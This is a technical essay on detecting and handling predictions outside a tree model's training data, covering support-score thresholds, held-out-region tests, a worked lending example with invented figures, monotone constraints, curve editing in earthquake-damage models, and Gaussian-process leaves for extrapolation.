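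A search that runs out of time has neither proved the rule nor found a violation, but an optimiser such as Gurobi can still return the most extreme prediction it has found. If that prediction is 93% for an applicant in an empty cell, a lender may have reason enough to act without knowing whether the maximum is 93% or 97%.

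## Setting the threshold and dealing with flagged cases

The user has to set a threshold to turn a support score into a flag. Meyer and Pebesma's cut-off shows how far from the training data cross-validation has tested the model, but it doesn't account for how much error the user can tolerate or how many cases staff can review. To choose a threshold that does, the user has to know how often predictions with low support are wrong.

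### Holding out whole regions

A random test split contains few cases with low support. The user can create more by removing a whole region from the training data, retraining the model on the rest and predicting the outcomes in the removed region.

*Citrine Informatics* (2026), a paper on a commercial platform for developing materials, warns that random splits can overstate accuracy in that field too, because researchers measure many small variations on a few successful materials.

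The usual alternative is leave-one-cluster-out cross-validation, which the review *Data-Driven Materials Discovery and Synthesis using Machine Learning Methods* (2022) credits to Meredig and colleagues. In *The Materials Simulation Toolkit for Machine Learning (MAST-ML)* (2019), an algorithm such as k-means first groups similar cases into clusters. Each cluster then serves once as the test set for a model trained on the others.

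Clusters can differ greatly in size, which is partly why Durdy, Gaultois and colleagues (2022) recommend a modified version of the method in *Random projections and Kernelised Leave One Cluster Out Cross-Validation*. If one cluster holds 80% of the borrowers, the model that predicts their outcomes trains on only the other 20%. Its errors then reflect a small training set as well as a gap in coverage.

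A held-out group may also be more similar to the training data than it seems. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, ran over 700 tests that each held out a group of materials, such as all those containing a certain element. In one database, XGBoost explained more than 95% of the variation in energy in 68% of the tests that left out an element. Most of the held-out materials lay in regions that the remaining data covered well. The features describe an element by properties such as its electronegativity, so a material with an unseen element can still have close neighbours.

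The models did badly on a few elements, including hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, and most test cases for those elements lay outside the training data. Adding training data from elsewhere helped little with such tests and sometimes made the predictions worse.

A lender that holds out one district could make the same mistake, because similar borrowers may live in other districts. It should therefore compute each held-out borrower's support score against the remaining data. The test is useful only if many of these scores are as poor as those of the applicants the lender wants to flag.

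### How error depends on support

After these tests, every held-out case has a support score and an error, and the user can plot one against the other. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, did this for four materials data sets and a synthetic one. Their score comes from a density estimate, which places a small bump on every training case and adds up the bumps at the new input:

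d(x) = 1 − density at x / highest density at any training case

The score is 0 where training cases are densest and 1 where none is within reach. Schultz and colleagues counted a prediction as reliable if its error was smaller than the average error of a model that always predicts the mean. They then looked for the cut-off on d that best separated reliable predictions from unreliable ones. The results for random forests were:

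| Data | Reliable among all predictions | Reliable among accepted predictions | Reliable predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 57% | 96% | 89% |
| Synthetic | 73% | 93% | 86% |
| Fluence | 74% | 74% | 100% |
| Steel strength | 64% | 64% | 100% |
| Superconductors | 62% | 62% | 100% |

On the last three data sets, the chosen cut-off accepted nearly everything, so the flag was useless. The score was much better at predicting the typical error of a group than at judging single predictions, which can be nearly right by luck. When Schultz and colleagues grouped predictions with similar scores, a cut-off separated reliable from unreliable groups perfectly on four data sets. On the superconductor data, it accepted only reliable groups but rejected 39% of the reliable ones. Schultz and colleagues acknowledge that the grouped results may be slightly optimistic because the score also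 defined the groups.

Part of the problem is how they chose the cut-off. They maximised F1, which combines the last two columns of the table into one number and gives a wrongly rejected prediction the same weight as a wrongly accepted one. They also offer the alternative of requiring a certain share of the accepted predictions to be reliable, then accepting as many as possible. *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024) applies their approach to 33 material properties and builds the cut-offs into the published models, so each new prediction comes with a label.

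### A worked example

Suppose a lender predicts the loss on each loan and counts an error of more than 1,000 as large. All numbers here are invented. The lender holds out each of 20 regions in turn and records how often errors are large in each band of the dissimilarity index, where higher values mean less support. Low-support cases are far more common in the held-out data than in its daily business, so it also counts how many of its last 10,000 applicants fall in each band.

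| Dissimilarity index | Large errors in held-out regions | Applicants | Expected large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 4% | 7,000 | 280 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 6% | 2,000 | 120 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 15% | 600 | 90 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 35% | 300 | 105 |
| above 0.8 | 60% | 100 | 60 |

The lender can now work out how many predictions each possible threshold would flag, how many of those would be false alarms (predictions without a large error), and how many large errors the threshold would miss.

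| Flag if the index is above | Flags | Large errors caught | False alarms | Large errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 595 |
| 0.6 | 400 | 165 | 235 | 490 |
| 0.4 | 1,000 | 255 | 745 | 400 |
| 0.2 | 3,000 | 375 | 2,625 | 280 |

If staff can review 500 of the 10,000 applications and the lender tolerates large errors in up to 20% of any band it accepts, the threshold should be 0.6. Most flagged applications will then be false alarms, and the lender will still miss three quarters of the large errors. But 280 of the 490 missed errors are in the best-supported band, where errors probably come from noise in the outcome, and no support score could catch them.

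Maximising F1 would set the threshold at 0.8 instead. With these numbers, flagging a band raises F1 only if more than about half of its predictions have large errors, so the lender would accept 300 predictions that each have a 35% chance of a large error.

Costs give a better rule. A referral pays for itself if

share of large errors × share the reviewer corrects × cost of a large error > cost of a review

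If a review costs 100, a large error costs 2,000 and reviewers correct half of the large errors, referral saves money wherever more than 10% of predictions have large errors. The threshold should then be 0.4. This would require 1,000 reviews, twice what the staff can handle, so the lender would have to pay for more reviewers. The 600 reviews added by lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 would cost 60,000 and correct 45 large errors, avoiding 90,000 in losses.

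The percentages are uncertain. If the 60% in the top band came from 40 borrowers, sampling error would be about 15 points either way. The uncertainty would be larger if all 40 lived in one or two held-out regions, because the model tends to make similar errors on borrowers in the same region. The number of regions therefore matters more than the number of borrowers.

### Regions where no outcomes exist

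Held-out tests can only use regions that have outcomes, so they can't measure how the model behaves in a region that has none. In the original four-cell table, the lender can hold out each filled cell in turn and retrain the model on the other two:

| Held-out cell | Prediction | Observed default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low debt, low rent | 60% | 10% |
| High debt, low rent | 10% | 60% |
| Low debt, high rent | 10% | 60% |

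All three errors are 50 points, which is a good reason to flag the empty cell, but they don't show how wrong the 95% prediction is or in which direction. In these tests, the model never adds a contribution from debt to one from rent, because each time one of the two is missing or both features are low.

For a closer imitation, the lender can use two features for which it has cases of all four combinations, such as debt and length of employment. It holds out borrowers with high debt and short employment, so the model must add the two features' contributions for a combination missing from its training data. If the sums are accurate for many such pairs of features, the lender has some reason to trust addition in general, though debt and rent could still be an exception.

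The empty cell may also differ from every held-out region because the lender turned away the applicants who belonged there, perhaps for good reasons, whereas it accepted all the held-out borrowers. If the highest dissimilarity index in the tests was 0.9, any error rate given for an index of 1.3 is a guess.

### Choosing a response

How to handle a flagged case depends on how often similar cases will occur and what the user knows about the region from sources other than the training data.

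| Response | When it fits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Decline to predict | Flags are rare, or the question makes no sense in the region | Reviews and delays |
| Collect outcomes there | Similar cases will keep coming, and some bad outcomes are affordable | Bad outcomes during the trial |
| Constrain the model | Experts know the direction of an effect or a limit on the output | Accuracy where the data disagree |
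| Edit the model | Its parts are visible, and an expert can tell which part is wrong | Accuracy, and new errors |
| Extrapolate differently | The user needs an estimate and expects trends to continue | Reliance on an untested assumption |

In their work on treatment effects, Wang and colleagues base the choice between excluding patients and extrapolating to them on why the data are missing. If patients of a certain kind could never receive a treatment, its effect on them is irrelevant, and the researcher can leave them out. But if patients are missing only because of selection or a small sample, the effect still matters and the researcher may have to extrapolate.

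The lender's empty cell is of the second kind, since applicants with high debt and high rent do exist. A loan officer has no past cases to go by either, so referring these applicants helps only if the officer can obtain information that the table lacks, such as bank statements. The officer should probably not see the 95%, because it would look like evidence. If referrals usually end in refusal, the cell stays empty.

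### Collecting outcomes in the region

A small trial can be enough to choose between two very different estimates. Suppose the lender wants to know whether the default rate in the empty cell is closer to 60% or to 95%, and makes 20 loans there. It expects 12 defaults at the lower rate and 19 at the higher. If it takes 16 or more defaults as a sign of the higher rate, it has about a 5% chance of error if the true rate is 60% and less than 1% if it is 95%. Since most of the loans are likely to default, it makes sense to keep them small.

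The model must also be able to fit the new data. If 12 of the 20 borrowers default and the lender retrains its one-split trees on the enlarged table, the prediction for the cell falls only from 95% to 88%, and the predictions for the other cells worsen from 10% to 16% and from 60% to 54%. A sum of one-split trees can't match all four rates, and the 20 new borrowers are outweighed by the other 300. Trees of depth two can match all four rates and would predict 60% for this cell.

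### Constraints on direction

A monotone constraint forces a prediction to move in only one direction as a feature increases. XGBoost can enforce it while growing each tree. In *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, the models of earthquake damage in Christchurch broke all four of Kumar's rules, and he used monotone constraints to try to repair them.

| Model | Constrained features | Test accuracy | Rules met |
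|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | none | 82.5% | 0 of 4 |
| XGBoost | groundwater, distance, shaking | 69.3% | 1 of 4 |
| Additive model | none | 80.1% | 0 of 4 |
| Additive model | shaking | 70.5% | 1 of 4 |
| Additive model | all four | 67.2% | 3 of 4 |

The additive model sums curves for single features and tables for pairs. Since 58% of the sites did not spread, always predicting "no spreading" would be right about 58% of the time. The constraints therefore removed more than half of XGBoost's advantage over that guess. The choice of settings hardly mattered. Kumar trained 33 variants, and those with constraints reached 67% to 71% accuracy, compared with 74% to 84% for the others.

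Constrained XGBoost met only the rule that stronger shaking must not lower the predicted risk. The other rules limit the output itself, which a constraint on direction can't enforce. Suppose a site close to a river has log-odds of 3.0 with groundwater at 1 metre. If the prediction can't rise as the groundwater gets deeper, log-odds of 2.9 at 5 metres would satisfy the constraint, but the rule requires 0 or less. The lender's model has the same problem, because its predictions already rise with debt and with rent, so a monotone constraint on both would leave the 95% unchanged.

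The fully constrained model still broke the rule on deep groundwater. Kumar calls the margin thin because the counterexample had a predicted probability of only 50.3%. But the solver stops at the first counterexample it finds, and this one had a slope of 2.5% and shaking of 0.46 g. If the model's prediction can only rise with slope and shaking, it is highest at the steepest slope and strongest shaking, where it may be well above 50.3%. With all four features constrained, the worst case could be found without a solver, by making a single prediction with each feature set to the value within the rule's range that raises the prediction most.

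The accuracy figures probably overstate how much the constraints would reduce accuracy elsewhere. Most of the strongly shaken sites with shallow groundwater did not spread, which Hsiao and colleagues attribute to a missing feature such as soil type. An unconstrained model can learn this local pattern, which raises its test accuracy because the test sites come from the same area. In a city with different soil, the pattern could make predictions less accurate, but neither study tested a model on another earthquake.

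Capping the log-odds at 0 wherever a rule forbids a prediction of spreading might have a much smaller downside. Kumar mentions this as a possible extension but did not test it. Caps would enforce the three rules that set limits, and would change the predictions of unconstrained XGBoost only at sites where they now break those rules. However, a cap creates a sudden jump at the edge of the region, and the capped value comes from the expert who set the limit, not from data.

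### Editing the curves

Hsiao and colleagues instead edited their additive model after training, changing the curves for groundwater, distance and shaking, and the three tables that combine these features. They left elevation unchanged because its physical meaning was unclear, and slope because it had little effect.

For each curve, they took 100 evenly spaced points and discarded those that contradicted soil mechanics. In the groundwater curve, these were the points below 0.7 metres and between 1.0 and 1.5 metres. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the remaining points:

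f(x) = c / (1 + e^(−a(x − b))) + d

This curve can only rise or only fall, and it levels off at both ends, so extreme values can't add ever larger contributions. It fitted the distance curve poorly, so they drew a step there by hand, reasoning that only a nearby river gives the ground an open edge to slide towards.

Each table has 30 × 30 cells. Hsiao and colleagues built a replacement by adding the two edited curves in every cell and rescaling the result to the original table's lowest and highest values. They replaced only the cells where the two versions differed by more than 40% of the original range. For groundwater and shaking, they replaced about 12% of the cells.

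Accuracy on the test sites fell from 79.9% to 75.0%, a drop of 4.9 points. Kumar's paper reports a drop of about 10 points, but the original results don't support that figure. It may come from an earlier draft, since Kumar cites the work as a manuscript in preparation, or from precision (the share of predicted spreading sites that did spread), which fell from 0.82 to 0.72. The edit corrected 56 predictions and introduced 109 new errors, 78 of them false alarms.

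An edit can create a confident prediction that the data don't support. One of the new false alarms is a site that did not spread, 90 metres from a river with shaking of 0.52 g. The original table for distance and shaking lowered the site's log-odds by 3.7, and the edited table raises them by 3.2. Hsiao and colleagues argue that the original model was right for the wrong reason, and that the edited model's reasoning is sound but its information incomplete. That is plausible if soil type explains the outcome, but it doesn't justify the size of the new contribution. The rescaling gives the table's highest score to whichever cell has the highest sum, regardless of what happened at the sites in that cell. In the replaced cells, the model also counts each feature's effect twice, once in the feature's own curve and again in the table.

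The drop in performance looks smaller than that from a constraint on shaking, which took Kumar's additive model from 80.1% to 70.5%. The two drops are not directly comparable, because Hsiao and colleagues' model also uses elevation. They did not change its table for elevation and shaking, so stronger shaking may still lower the predicted risk at some elevations.

### Gaussian processes in the leaves

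A user who needs an estimate in the empty region can also use the Gaussian-process leaves of Wang and colleagues or Andonovikj and colleagues. Both methods predict numerical outcomes, such as the loss on a loan.

Wang and colleagues apply theirs to a Bayesian sum of trees and make the switch separately in each tree. If the new case is inside the range of the leaf's training data, the tree contributes its usual constant. They trim this range to its central 95% so that outliers don't stretch it. If the case is outside, the tree contributes a random draw from a Gaussian process based on up to 100 of the leaf's training cases. Repeating this over many sampled versions of the model gives an interval. The process treats two cases as correlated according to their distance, measured in multiples of each feature's range in the leaf:

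correlation = exp(−0.05 × sum of squared distances)

For a difference in one feature, the correlation is 95% at a distance of one range, 29% at five and under 1% at ten. As the new case gets further away, the process returns towards the leaf's constant and the interval widens. Wang and colleagues chose the factor of 0.05 in advance, so the data don't affect how fast this happens.

The tests of the method used four artificial functions with ten features and 200 training cases. The next table gives the coverage of 90% intervals for test cases outside the training range.

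| True function | Ordinary Bayesian trees | With Gaussian processes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 58% | 82% |
| Rising with distance from a fixed point | 30% | 47% |
| Sine wave, square and product | 62% | 71% |
| Largest of three features | 77% | 87% |

The intervals' coverage improved every time but never reached 90%. The second function keeps rising outside the training range, so intervals that were 14% wider were still far too narrow.

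The switch would also miss the empty cell in the lender's yes-or-no table. In each tree, the process uses only the features that the tree split on along the path to the leaf. The high-debt borrowers all have low rent, so no tree can split them by rent, and an applicant with high debt and high rent gets almost the same value as the ordinary leaf value.

Andonovikj and colleagues use a single tree whose splits compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. Their switch is gradual. If D is the new case's distance from the centre of the leaf's training data, scaled by spread and correlation, the Gaussian process gets the weight

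w = 1 / (1 + e^(−(D − τ) / T))

and the leaf's mean gets the rest. With τ = 5 and T = 0.5, for example, the weight is 12% at a distance of 4, 50% at 5 and 88% at 6. By default, τ is the distance that 99% of training cases do not exceed, so the process has little influence on ordinary cases.

On random splits of 20 data sets, this tree had a lower error than the same tree without Gaussian processes on 14, tied on one and did worse on five. Six of the 14 gains were 0.12 percentage points or less. The comparison also favoured the new method, because for each test fold Andonovikj and colleagues tried two types of Gaussian process and kept the one with the lower error on that fold. They did not compare the tree with a forest or a boosted model.

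Their extrapolation test used the function y = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ plus a little noise. They trained on values between 0 and 1 and tested on values between 1.3 and 2. The Gaussian processes reduced the error substantially, and the reported uncertainty rose with distance from the data. The researchers did not report how often the resulting intervals contained the true value.

This result depends on the function staying the same outside the training range. At the point (2, 2, 2) the true value is 12, while the training outcomes reach only about 6, so a constant leaf must be far too low. If the outcome had levelled off at 6, the constant would have been right and a continued straight line would have been wrong by 6. The training data would be identical in both cases. Wang and colleagues concede that extrapolation "always requires a leap of faith", and for treatment effects they explicitly assume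 that the effect does not change abruptly where the data end. A lender can consider whether that is plausible for borrowers with high debt and high rent, but only outcomes from such borrowers would test it.
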